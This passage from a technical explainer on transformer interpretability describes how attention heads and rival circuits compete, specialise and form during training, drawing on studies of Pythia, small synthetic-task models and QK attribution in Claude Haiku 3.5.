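The clearest examples of suppressing heads outside GPT-2 are in *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which followed Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training. All three went through an early stage where they preferred the repeated name. At its lowest point, the smallest model chose the correct name only 32% of the time. Dahiya and Blondin identified heads that were copying the repeated name, and replacing those heads' outputs with averages improved the correct name's position in every model.

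In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, one head attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit. Like head 10.7, it suppresses a name, but this name is the wrong answer, so suppressing it helps the model. At the low point earlier in training, the head gave that name less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on its logit. Replacing the corresponding head's parameters in each early model with their fully trained values produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring, so other parts of the circuit must also have been unfinished.

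## Heads that compete for the strongest pattern during training

Heads such as the one in Pythia that suppresses the repeated name acquire their roles gradually, and they can compete with each other as they do. This differs from the competition between " Karl" and "Israel", where tokens compete for attention inside one head as the model reads a text. Heads in the same layer don't take attention from one another, but the same prediction error drives all their updates during training. Once some heads have removed the part of the error that a pattern accounts for, training does little to push the others toward learning that pattern too.

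### Patterns of unequal strength

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, designed a task with three patterns of known strength. The model reads a sequence drawn from 50 tokens, and each new token depends on the 12 before it:

$$x_t \sim \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{3} A_k \sum_{i\in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i}\Bigr)$$

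Each $x$ is a vector of 50 numbers with a 1 for its token and 0 elsewhere. The sets $I(1)$, $I(2)$ and $I(3)$ contain the most recent four positions, the four before those, and the oldest four. Every $\alpha_i$ is 1/4, so the formula averages the tokens in each group and multiplies the average by that group's matrix $A_k$.

The matrices are random rotations scaled by 28.9, 17 and 10. If the four tokens in a group are all different, the first group typically moves a logit by about 2.0, the second by 1.2 and the third by 0.7.

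Three heads can solve the task if each handles one group. Each head attends equally to its four positions, and its output-value circuit applies the matching matrix.

The heads could also solve the task without taking one group each. With two groups of one token each, one head could split its attention 2/3 to 1/3 and apply $2A_1-A_2$, while another splits it 1/3 to 2/3 and applies $2A_2-A_1$. The two outputs add up to exactly the right logits. With separate groups, training still produced one head per group.

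### From one shared pattern to three

Yüksel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with three heads and recorded where the heads attended:

| Training step | Heads on the first group | Heads on the second group | Heads on the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, attention is uniform | none | none |
| 60 | three, with some attention left on the second group | none | none |
| 300 | two | one | none |
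| 1,000 | one | one | one |

During the early stage of training, called the competitive phase, all heads learn the same pattern. They specialise in different patterns later, during the cooperative phase.

Attention maps can't show whether the model has learned what to do with the tokens it attends to. To check this, the researchers trained other transformers on only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens of context, and compared their predictions with those of the full model throughout its training. Measured by KL divergence, the full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. To predict like the 4-token model, the full model needed both the right positions and a good approximation of $A_1$, so it must have learned the two together. Comparisons with the true formula, cut off after one, two or three groups, gave the same sequence.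 The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains also went through simpler predictors before reaching better ones.

### Why similar heads learn the same pattern

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler version of the task with squared error, unlimited data and one position per group. Head $k$ has a matrix $V_k$, which combines its value and output matrices, and a list of attention weights $s_k$ that depends only on position. The target and the model's prediction are then

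$$G=\sum_k m_k\,V_k^*\otimes s_k^*,\qquad P=\sum_k V_k\otimes s_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, $V_k^*$ is its matrix scaled to length 1, and $s_k^*$ puts all the attention on its position. The product $V\otimes s$ lists the matrix applied at each position, which is $V$ times the attention there. Apart from unavoidable noise, the loss is $\tfrac12\lVert G-P\rVert^2$, and training changes each head at the rates

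$$\dot V_k=(G-P)\,s_k,\qquad \dot s_k=\Pi(s_k)^2\,V_k^{\top}(G-P)$$

where $\Pi(s)=\mathrm{diag}(s)-ss^{\top}$ comes from the softmax.

The error $G-P$ is the same for every head, so two heads with identical matrices and attention weights receive identical updates and stay identical. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if the heads start a small distance $\varepsilon$ from a common path, the distance grows no faster than $\varepsilon e^{ct}$, for some constant $c$, up to time $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2c)$. At that time the distance is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so heads that start 0.0001 from the common path are still within 0.01 of it.

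The common path leads to the strongest pattern. Suppose the matrices start at zero and the attention is uniform over $T$ positions. The attention doesn't move at first, since a head that writes nothing has no effect wherever it attends. The matrices begin to grow towards a mixture of all the patterns, and the attention on position $k$ then changes in proportion to

$$m_k^2-\frac1T\sum_j m_j^2$$

In the researchers' simulation, which has 40 positions and pattern strengths of 2.89, 1.7 and 1, this comes to 8.05, 2.58 and 0.69. Attention to the first pattern's position therefore grows about three times as fast as attention to the second's. As it grows, the matrices fit the first pattern better, which further increases attention to its position.

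Identical heads end up putting all their attention on the first position and learning $V_k=(m_1/h)V_1^*$, where $h$ is the number of heads. With three heads, each supplies a third of the first pattern, so together they do no more than one head could. At the pattern strengths used in the simulation, learning the first pattern removes 68% of the initial squared error. The second pattern accounts for another 24% and the third for 8%, and the model can't reduce this remaining error while its heads stay identical.

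During this phase, the heads share the first pattern, equally in the idealised case, and no head displaces another from it. The name "competitive" is therefore slightly misleading.

### How a head breaks away

Even within a single head, a strong first pattern delays learning of a second, because attention concentrated on one position is slow to move. If the head gives a share $p$ of its attention to one position and the rest to another, the softmax multiplies the speed of any shift between them by $2p^2(1-p)^2$. This factor is 0.125 at an even split but about 0.0002 when $p$ is 99%, which makes the shift more than 600 times slower.

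If a head still gives a small share $\varepsilon$ of its attention to the second position, its matrix grows towards the second pattern at a rate of order $\varepsilon$, while its attention moves at a rate of order $\varepsilon^3$, so the matrix can change sooner than the attention. Small random differences from initialisation determine which head changes first. Yüksel and colleagues call this the offshooting head.

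For a while, this head makes a new error. Its matrix already includes part of $V_2^*$, but most of its attention is still on the first position, so it applies the second pattern's matrix to the wrong token. The other heads correct for this by learning the opposite. If they adjust quickly enough, their matrices stay close to

$$V_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{h-1}\bigl(m_1V_1^*-p\,V'\bigr)$$

where $V'$ is the offshooting head's matrix and $p$ is now its attention to the first position. The table shows what this means for three heads if the offshooting head's matrix contains $2V_2^*$ throughout and it attends only to the first two positions:

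| Attention to first position | $V_2^*$ wrongly applied there | Correction from each other head | $V_2^*$ correctly applied at the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 |

As the head's attention moves to the second position, the error and the corrections both disappear. The head learns the second pattern, the others share the first, and another head can then switch to the third.

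Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary corrections in a simplified transformer trained on the original task. As head 2 took up the second group, the value matrices of heads 1 and 3 became negatively aligned with $A_2$. When head 3 moved to the third group, head 1 became negatively aligned with $A_3$. The negative alignment supports the theory more than the order of the stages does, because few explanations would predict it, while many would predict that the strongest pattern comes first.

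The proofs cover each stage of training separately rather than a whole run, and each starts from a point that already slightly favours the next pattern. The proof for the departing head also assumes that the other heads adjust instantly and that this head never returns to the first position.

### Identical heads, equal patterns and little data

When Yüksel and colleagues gave all the heads identical starting weights, the simplified transformer learned only the first pattern. Very small random differences were enough to avoid this, but they made learning slower.

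The three stages depend on the groups having unequal strengths. When all three groups were equally strong, the model learned a random one first and then the other two together. When each group was 1.3 times as strong as the next, the model went through three stages, but they overlapped.

The stages still appeared when the researchers made the oldest group the strongest, used a different optimiser or sampled new data at every step. When the groups overlapped, it was less clear which positions mattered most, and models with three and four heads learned them in different orders.

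The standard training set had 9,000 sequences. With fewer sequences, the model completed fewer stages. With 600, it attended mainly to the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third. More training on the same data didn't bring out the weakest pattern, even after the model had begun to overfit.

Yüksel and colleagues connect the missing stages to early stopping, which ends training when performance on new data stops improving. Alternatively, a small dataset may contain too little evidence of the weak pattern, however long training lasts. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied this possibility in *Attention Head Specialization*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Its heads must use hidden features of different strengths to find one informative token among noise. They calculated the best solution for a given dataset size, regardless of the route training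 takes. As the dataset grows, that solution includes the strongest feature first and weaker ones later.

They also connect the amount of data to the training time. Let $\alpha_c$ be the number of training sequences per embedding dimension at which the first feature appears, and $\tau$ the time it takes to appear when every step uses new data. For strong regularisation $\lambda$, a high dimension $D$ and small random initial weights of size $\eta$, they find

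$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda}\to\frac1C,\qquad \frac{\tau}{\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)}\to\frac1C$$

where $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards in the direction of that feature. A feature that takes longer to learn for this reason would also need more data. The formula covers only the first feature to appear, and the calculation relies on a standard assumption from statistical physics that the researchers checked with simulations but did not prove for this case.

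Catteau and colleagues saw something similar in real text. When they trained a small version of BERT on datasets of different sizes, heads that follow grammatical relations appeared sharply within a certain range of dataset sizes. They measured the models at early-stopped checkpoints, so the experiment can't separate the effect of too little data from that of too little training.

Their solvable model also shows that heads can differ without having learned different features. With little data and weak regularisation, two heads became different because they fitted accidental details of the training set. Different attention maps are therefore weak evidence that heads have learned different features.

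### Sixteen heads that count

A task with one main pattern puts less pressure on heads to learn different patterns. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues, 2025), small transformers read a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s that ends in an equals sign. The models must output 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end token. The main model has one attention layer with 16 heads, no MLP and no position information.

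A single head can compare the number of 0s and 1s by attending equally to every 0 and 1 and ignoring 2s. Its output then falls between the value vectors for 0 and 1. On a string with 60 ones and 40 zeros, the output is 60% of the way from the vector for 0 to the vector for 1, so a threshold at the midpoint shows which digit is more common.

Zsámboki and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output to find out what information it contained. The classifier exceeded 98% accuracy for about half the heads and did little better than guessing for about 40%. The researchers then tested each head through the model's own output layer, with all the other heads ablated, and all but one scored 50%.

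Groups of three or four heads usually contained enough information for a nearly perfect answer, but the model needed all 16 to reach full accuracy with its own output layer. Most heads pushed the output strongly towards either 4 or 5 regardless of the count, and these biases balanced out only when the heads were combined. Zsámboki and colleagues attribute the biases to the end token, which the same output layer has to produce after a 4 or 5. They conclude that the heads are redundant for counting but must be combined unevenly to produce the full output.

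Some heads failed because of blocking between tokens. One gave each 0 about 4,900 times as much attention as each 1. Even against a hundred 1s, a single 0 gets 98% of the attention the two digits receive, so the output hardly changes with the count. Another failed head gave each 2 about twice as much attention as each 0, which added noise. When the researchers restricted attention to 0s and 1s and set the ratio of attention per 0 to attention per 1 anywhere from 0.1 to 10, nearly every head could support an accurate classifier. The failures therefore came mainly from where the heads attended, not from their value vectors.

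In smaller models with two-dimensional embeddings, 9.7% of heads trained alone passed 98% accuracy, compared with 2.0% of heads trained in groups of 64. A comparison with one-dimensional embeddings also favored heads trained alone, but its reported total of 1,920 heads is wrong, because 20 models with 64 heads each have 1,280. Perhaps a head learns less when others have already reduced the shared error, though the researchers did not test this.

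A group of 64 heads may still be more likely to contain a good one. If each head independently had a 2% chance of being good, the group's chance of containing at least one good head would be $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. The heads share an embedding, so their chances are probably not independent. But Zsámboki and colleagues found in their main experiments that larger models with more heads learned the task more reliably.

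### More heads and the chance of finding a pattern

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of heads more systematically. In one of their tasks, the model reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if the sum of three particular input bits is odd and 0 if it is even, so the model has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

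In a one-layer transformer with eight heads, the loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as the model learned to compute a single output bit. At one drop, two heads simultaneously switched from nearly uniform attention to a focused pattern, and together they covered the three input bits. The order and timing of the drops depended on the random seed.

Raising the attention scores of the right input bits in every head removed the flat periods, and the model learned almost immediately. Most of the training time had therefore gone into finding the right positions, while computing the answer from them was comparatively easy.

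More heads consistently led to a lower final loss when each head kept the same size. Adding heads this way also makes the model larger, so Baherwani and colleagues also tried dividing a fixed width of 128 among 1 to 128 heads. Even 128 one-dimensional heads learned the task quickly. Heads that small learned much more slowly on a second task, where the model must infer a rule from earlier states and apply it to neighbouring cells. They probably had too little room to store information about the rule.

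Baherwani and colleagues hypothesize that each head searches for the pattern independently, but they did not measure separate searches. If so, and if each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern within a given time, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 34% with 8 heads, 81% with 32 and 99.9% with 128. Yüksel and colleagues' theory gives a reason to doubt full independence, because heads that start out similar receive similar updates and can change together for a long time. More heads could also help by sharing the work on one pattern, as the two heads above did, or by making it more likely that one starts out different enough to diverge from the others.

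The researchers also found sudden changes in Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. When a model first solved a task such as repeating a string, they copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so the change in attention accounted for much of it. Larger models solved the tasks earlier on average, but they differ from smaller ones in more than their number of heads, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra heads.

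### What depends on the task

In all three studies, several heads worked on the same pattern, and they were not clearly specialised at the start of training. Whether they specialised later depended on what remained to be learned. Yüksel's heads had two more groups to learn, and one head could not apply a different matrix to each group. In the counting task, one comparison was enough, so training did not push the successful heads to specialise.

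In the task with output bits, a head can follow a different pattern at each output position, because each position has its own softmax. So the patterns for two bits don't block each other inside the head, though they would if the model had to read both bits from the same position. All the output bits also count equally towards the loss, which may be why their order varied with the seed. In Yüksel's model, the first group was likewise random when the groups were equally strong.

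Strongest-first learning also occurs with non-positional patterns. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed the training of heads that recognise an informative token by its content. When the signal had a constant part, all the heads first moved towards it together, then separated along the remaining features, from strongest to weakest. The heads learned two equally strong features at the same time, whereas Yüksel's model learned one of its three equal groups before the other two.

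With two features, four softmax heads learned the four combinations of positive and negative versions of both, rather than one feature each. In this model, heads that don't match the current signal add noise to the average output. Sagitova and colleagues note that spare heads become harmless in another solvable task, in-context linear regression. The effect of extra heads therefore depends on how the model combines their outputs.

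Sagitova and colleagues also replaced the heads' separate softmaxes with one whose denominator is shared across all heads. High scores in one head then reduce the attention weights in the others, so the heads compete for attention as tokens do within a single head. With this change, each head tended to learn a single feature.

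## Rival circuits for the same task during training

The heads in the previous section competed to learn individual patterns. Whole circuits that could each solve the task alone can also compete, because they too learn from a shared prediction error. But rival circuits may also share parts, and then training one can help the other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) call this mixture "strategy coopetition", after a game theory term for competitors who also cooperate.

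### Two ways to label a character

Singh's team trained an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads. The model receives two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and must label a third image, the query. The query always shows the same character as one of the first two images, usually in a different drawing. There are 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character keeps its label throughout training.

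The model can find the answer in two ways. With the in-context strategy, it compares the query with the two earlier images and copies the label that follows the matching image. With the stored-label strategy, its weights link the query to the usual label, which the model then finds in the context and copies. This second strategy still needs the context, since the model almost never produced the right label when it was missing from the input.

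Both strategies give the same answer on training sequences, so Singh and colleagues tested the model with swapped labels. If character X normally has label 24 and Y has label 25, the test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then prompts the model for X's label. The in-context strategy gives 25, while the stored-label strategy gives 24.

The in-context strategy appeared first and dominated for a while. It coexisted with the stored-label strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the stored-label strategy took over. By the end of training, the model picked the right label 98.7% of the time when that label appeared next to the wrong image, a test that only stored knowledge can solve. Choosing randomly between the two labels would score 50%.

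### What the two strategies share

In both strategies, the layer 2 heads attend from the query to a label and copy it. The strategies differ in the information that layer 1 adds at the label's position. Early in training, some layer 1 heads are previous-token heads, which attend from each label to the image before it, so layer 2 can find the label whose image matches the query. Later, the layer 1 heads attend from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads then add a stored prototype of the character the label stands for, but they couldn't verify this directly. If so, layer 2 could compare the query with the prototype instead of the image.

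The strategies therefore compete for the attention of layer 1, because a head that attends more to the label has less left for the image. In an invented example, a match between two drawings of the same character is worth a score of 7 in layer 2, and a match between a drawing and its prototype is worth 10. Each score is multiplied by the share of layer 1's attention that supplies it:

| Layer 1's attention to the image | Score of the right label in training | Swapped labels: score of the in-context answer | Swapped labels: score of the stored answer | Layer 2's weight on the in-context answer |
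|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | under 0.001 |

On training sequences, the correct label has the highest score in every row, so training accuracy would hardly show the switch away from the in-context strategy. The correct label's score still rises as attention moves away from the image, which creates pressure during training to make that switch.

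To test this account, Singh and colleagues combined parts of the model from different points in training. When they replaced layer 2 and the unembedding at each checkpoint with their final versions, the model's behavior barely changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the embedding and layer 1 at a checkpoint, the change of strategy stopped there. The change must therefore come mainly from the first half of the model.

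### How one strategy helps the other

When Singh and colleagues gave the characters new random labels in every sequence, only the in-context strategy could work, yet the model struggled to learn it. The model learned it quickly once they supplied layer 2 and the unembedding from the end of the original run, when that model already used stored labels, and held those weights fixed.

But that model had used the in-context strategy earlier, and its layer 2 might have kept traces of it. The researchers therefore trained another model on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve. The new model's layer 2 also made in-context learning possible, but only if they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that, the layer had presumably not learned enough to be useful, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

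They also switched this model to the original data at different points. The in-context strategy appeared and then faded if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late. So the in-context strategy benefits from a partly developed rival but cannot displace a fully developed one. This may also explain why it did not emerge with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, a set small enough to memorise quickly.

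The cooperation in this case seems to run mainly one way, since there is much less evidence that the in-context strategy helps the stored-label strategy. When the researchers prevented layer 1 from attending to the previous token, the in-context strategy could not form, but the stored-label strategy developed at nearly its usual pace. A one-layer model can also learn the stored-label strategy.

### Making the in-context strategy last

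Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a small mathematical model. Vectors $a$ and $d$ represent the two roles of layer 1, and $b$ and $c$ represent the shared parts of layer 2. Asterisks mark the correct values:

$$E_1=\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2,\qquad E_2=\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal L=(E_1+\mu)\,E_2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

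$E_1$ is the in-context circuit's error and $E_2$ is the stored-label circuit's error. The last term penalises the model for having both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ is slower to learn because it has 160 entries and $a$ has 20. Both $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are 0.1.

The first term pushes $E_2$ down in proportion to $E_1+\mu$. If $E_1$ starts at 1 and $\mu$ is 0.1, learning the faster in-context circuit cuts this factor from 1.1 to 0.1, which slows the learning of the rival circuit but doesn't stop it. Once $E_2$ reaches zero, the first term no longer keeps $a$ in place, and the penalty drives $a$ to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, learning the in-context circuit removes the push on $E_2$, and the in-context circuit stays.

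Here $\mu$ stands for a lasting disadvantage of the in-context circuit. Singh and colleagues suspected that this disadvantage arose in the real model because the circuit had to match different drawings of the same character. When they made the query identical to the matching image in the context, the in-context strategy lasted to the end of training. In the invented table, this change would raise the 7 to 10, and moving layer 1's attention would bring no gain.

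The change had a similar effect in 12-layer transformers with MLPs, where the in-context strategy showed no sign of fading. But the change also makes the task easier, because the model only has to recognise an identical image, so the ability that lasts may be narrower than the original one. It's hard to be sure which strategy is final, because in one two-layer model with MLPs, the in-context strategy faded and later came back.

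### Four algorithms for a mixture of Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found a similar rise and fall in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. Edelman and colleagues had used a new chain for every sequence, which left nothing to memorise. Park's team drew every sequence from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten possible tokens. A model can then estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence (inference) or work out which training chain probably produced the sequence (retrieval).

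Retrieval predicts token $j$ after token $i$ with probability

$$p(j)\propto\sum_n p_n\,L_n\,T_n(i,j)$$

where $T_n(i,j)$ is chain $n$'s probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, $p_n$ is how common the chain is in training, and $L_n$ is how well it fits the text so far. The fit can depend on single tokens (unigrams) or on pairs (bigrams). Inference can use either kind of statistic too, which makes four algorithms.

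Suppose that a model has trained on two equally common chains with the tokens A and B. One switches tokens 90% of the time and the other repeats them 90% of the time. The table gives each algorithm's probability that A comes next after a B:

| Algorithm | After "A B A B A B A B" | After a long text from a new chain that switches 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.9 | 0.9 |
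| Unigram inference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bigram inference | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both training chains produce A and B equally often, so unigram frequencies can't distinguish them. The seven switches in the short text favour the switching chain by about 4.8 million to 1, so bigram retrieval gets the right probability almost at once. But it can only choose among memorised chains, so it remains wrong on the new chain however long the text is.

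Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which algorithm a model was using. They shuffled the text, which harms only predictions based on bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), and they checked whether the model's predictions on a new chain were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. Models trained on few chains relied on retrieval, while those trained on many relied on inference. With enough chains, longer training moved the models from using unigrams to using bigrams.

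The in-context ability was temporary at intermediate diversity. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped suddenly after about 600 training steps and later rose, while the error on the training chains kept falling. Bigram retrieval predicts the training chains better than bigram inference does, but it takes longer to learn because the model has to memorise every chain.

### The output as a blend

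The change from one algorithm to another can be gradual. Park and colleagues described the model's predictions at each stage as a weighted average:

$$p_{\text{model}}\approx\sum_a w_a\,p_a,\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1$$

Here $p_a$ is the prediction of algorithm $a$, and the weights minimise the squared difference from the model's predictions. In the example above, a model with a weight of 0.7 on bigram inference and 0.3 on bigram retrieval would give A a probability of 0.69 on the new chain, instead of the true 0.6. This error grows with the weight on retrieval.

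Park and colleagues' fit was nearly perfect in all their settings. For a model trained on 64 chains, most of the weight moved from unigram to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. They fitted the weights on training chains only, but the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise, which is a stronger test than the fit.

A single mechanism could produce the same intermediate probabilities as four separate circuits, so a blend of outputs doesn't prove that the model contains all four. The researchers could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons once the model had returned to retrieval, but not while it relied on bigram inference. This is the best evidence for a change inside the model, but they describe it as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the algorithms share parts, as Singh's two strategies do.

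Greater capacity favoured memorisation. In a model four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with about 1,000 chains, 16 times as many as the narrower model needed. Park and colleagues conclude that the wider model learns retrieval faster, which leaves inference less chance to take over.

### When memorisation comes first

In both studies, the in-context solution had time to appear because memorising the data was slow. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analysed the opposite case in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Their model reads several pairs of tokens, then the first token of one of those pairs, and must give that pair's second token. It can find the answer with an induction head or, for common tokens, recall a memorised partner.

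Let $r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $v$ the share of common-token queries where the usual partner is wrong. Musat and colleagues prove that fully learned memorisation reduces the training signal for the induction circuit to about

$$r+(1-r)\,v$$

of its former size when the vocabulary is large. If $r$ and $v$ are both 0.1, only 19% remains, because memorisation already answers the other queries. In the main training run they describe, 90% of the tokens were rare, so the predicted reduction was at most 10% and the run hardly tests the formula.

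### Three possible induction circuits

Musat and colleagues also removed the option of memorising and studied competition among induction circuits. An induction circuit needs a previous-token head and a matching head in a later layer, so a model with three layers and one head per layer can form it in three ways:

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Matching head | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | layer 1 | layer 2 | $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ |
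| 1–3 | layer 1 | layer 3 | $\alpha,\beta',\gamma'$ |
| 2–3 | layer 2 | layer 3 | $\alpha',\beta'',\gamma'$ |

The $\alpha$ parts set how strongly a head attends to the previous token, the $\beta$ parts how strongly it matches the query, and the $\gamma$ parts how strongly the output uses the copied token. In several thousand runs, the researchers started $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and the other five parts at zero. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit's parts kept at a time and counted the circuit with the lowest loss as the winner.

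Whether a circuit won could depend on the starting size of parts outside it as well as its own. Circuit 2–3 tended to win when $\beta''$, one of its own parts, started large. But circuit 1–3 benefited from a large $\beta$, which it doesn't contain, and circuit 1–2 seemed to need a large $\beta''$ as well as a large $\beta$.

The shared part $\alpha$ may explain why a large $\beta$ helps circuit 1–3. Suppose that a circuit's effect is roughly the product of its three parts. The push on $\alpha$ is then proportional to $\beta\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raises this push from 0.02 to 0.12. Circuit 1–3 also benefits because it uses the same previous-token head. The two circuits do their matching in different layers and can grow together. The boundary between them is gradual in the map of winners by starting values.

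Circuit 2–3 has sharp boundaries with both others. In circuit 2–3, layer 2 must attend to the previous token, whereas circuit 1–2 uses that layer for matching. Circuit 2–3 also competes with circuit 1–3 over what layer 3 reads. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta''$ indirectly helps circuit 1–2 by strengthening circuit 2–3, which holds back circuit 1–3. Their plots of individual runs appear to support this, but they don't report testing it by removing circuit 2–3 during training.

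Circuits can share a part and still compete, as circuits 1–3 and 2–3 do with $\gamma'$. Competition seems to depend on whether their remaining parts require the same head to do different things, as Singh's strategies do in layer 1.

The setup is far simpler than ordinary training because the researchers fixed the value and output matrices and, after every step, removed any change outside the seven parts. In a normal model, all the starting weights vary at once, so predicting the winner is probably even harder.

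### Whether a visible induction pattern does the work

Attention patterns alone can't always show which circuit a model is using. On ordinary training sequences, the layer 2 heads in Singh's experiments attend to the label after the matching image under both strategies, much as induction heads would, so the swapped labels are needed to tell the strategies apart.

A head can also show a clear induction pattern without the model depending on it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted short snippets into the training text. Each snippet was a run of 20 random tokens, repeated once in forward or backward order. The snippets were frequent at first and gradually disappeared. Total training compute was the same with and without them.

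In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network. Performance on standard benchmarks barely changed, and the largest model did best on simple tasks such as capitalising words when trained only on natural text. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text also had the earlier and higher early peaks in induction activity, which doesn't fit well with Sabry and Belz's summary that the snippets reliably increase it.

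They then removed the heads with the strongest induction scores. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, which in models with at most 24 heads per layer means one head per layer. The table shows the relative change in performance on the simple tasks, with the effect of removing the same number of random heads in brackets:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
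|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With backward copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every case, so these heads contribute. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained only on natural text depend on them most, because their performance drops most at each size, but this is less certain. At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is 10.4 percentage points for natural text but 14.1 for forward copies. The 17% gain from removing random heads in the smallest model also suggests that the measurements are noisy.

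A smaller drop could mean that induction matters less to the model, or that other induction heads take over when the strongest one is removed. Sabry and Belz favour the second explanation for the models trained with snippets. Removing more and more of the high-scoring heads would help distinguish the two, because performance should eventually collapse if the remaining heads were compensating.

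## Whether the same interactions appear in larger models

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with a few layers or from GPT-2 small. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Attention weights are harder to interpret in a model like this, because a position often contains information that its token doesn't reveal.

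In one text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory", the first part of "Ivory Coast", puts 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two words have no obvious connection, but an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was responding at least partly to those features. The attention weights alone would show where it attended but not why.

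### Splitting a score into feature pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes QK attribution, a method for finding the features behind an attention score. Anthropic's earlier circuit diagrams treated attention weights as fixed. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", such a diagram could show only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally".

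The method uses the same feature pairs as the rules for GPT-2 small, but keeps the parts that those rules leave out:

$$s_{ij}=\Bigl(\sum_q f_q(x_i)\,d_q+b+\epsilon_i\Bigr)^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\Bigl(\sum_k f_k(x_j)\,d_k+b+\epsilon_j\Bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the sparse autoencoder's bias and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With these parts included, the terms add up to the whole score. (The formula leaves out the constant division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and any normalisation before the head.)

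In one of their examples, the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate interactions behind the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". A "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matched itself. They also saw a contribution from the query-side bias, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to names in general. With invented numbers, the score might split up like this:

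| Query side | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle | Key side: everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bias and error | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

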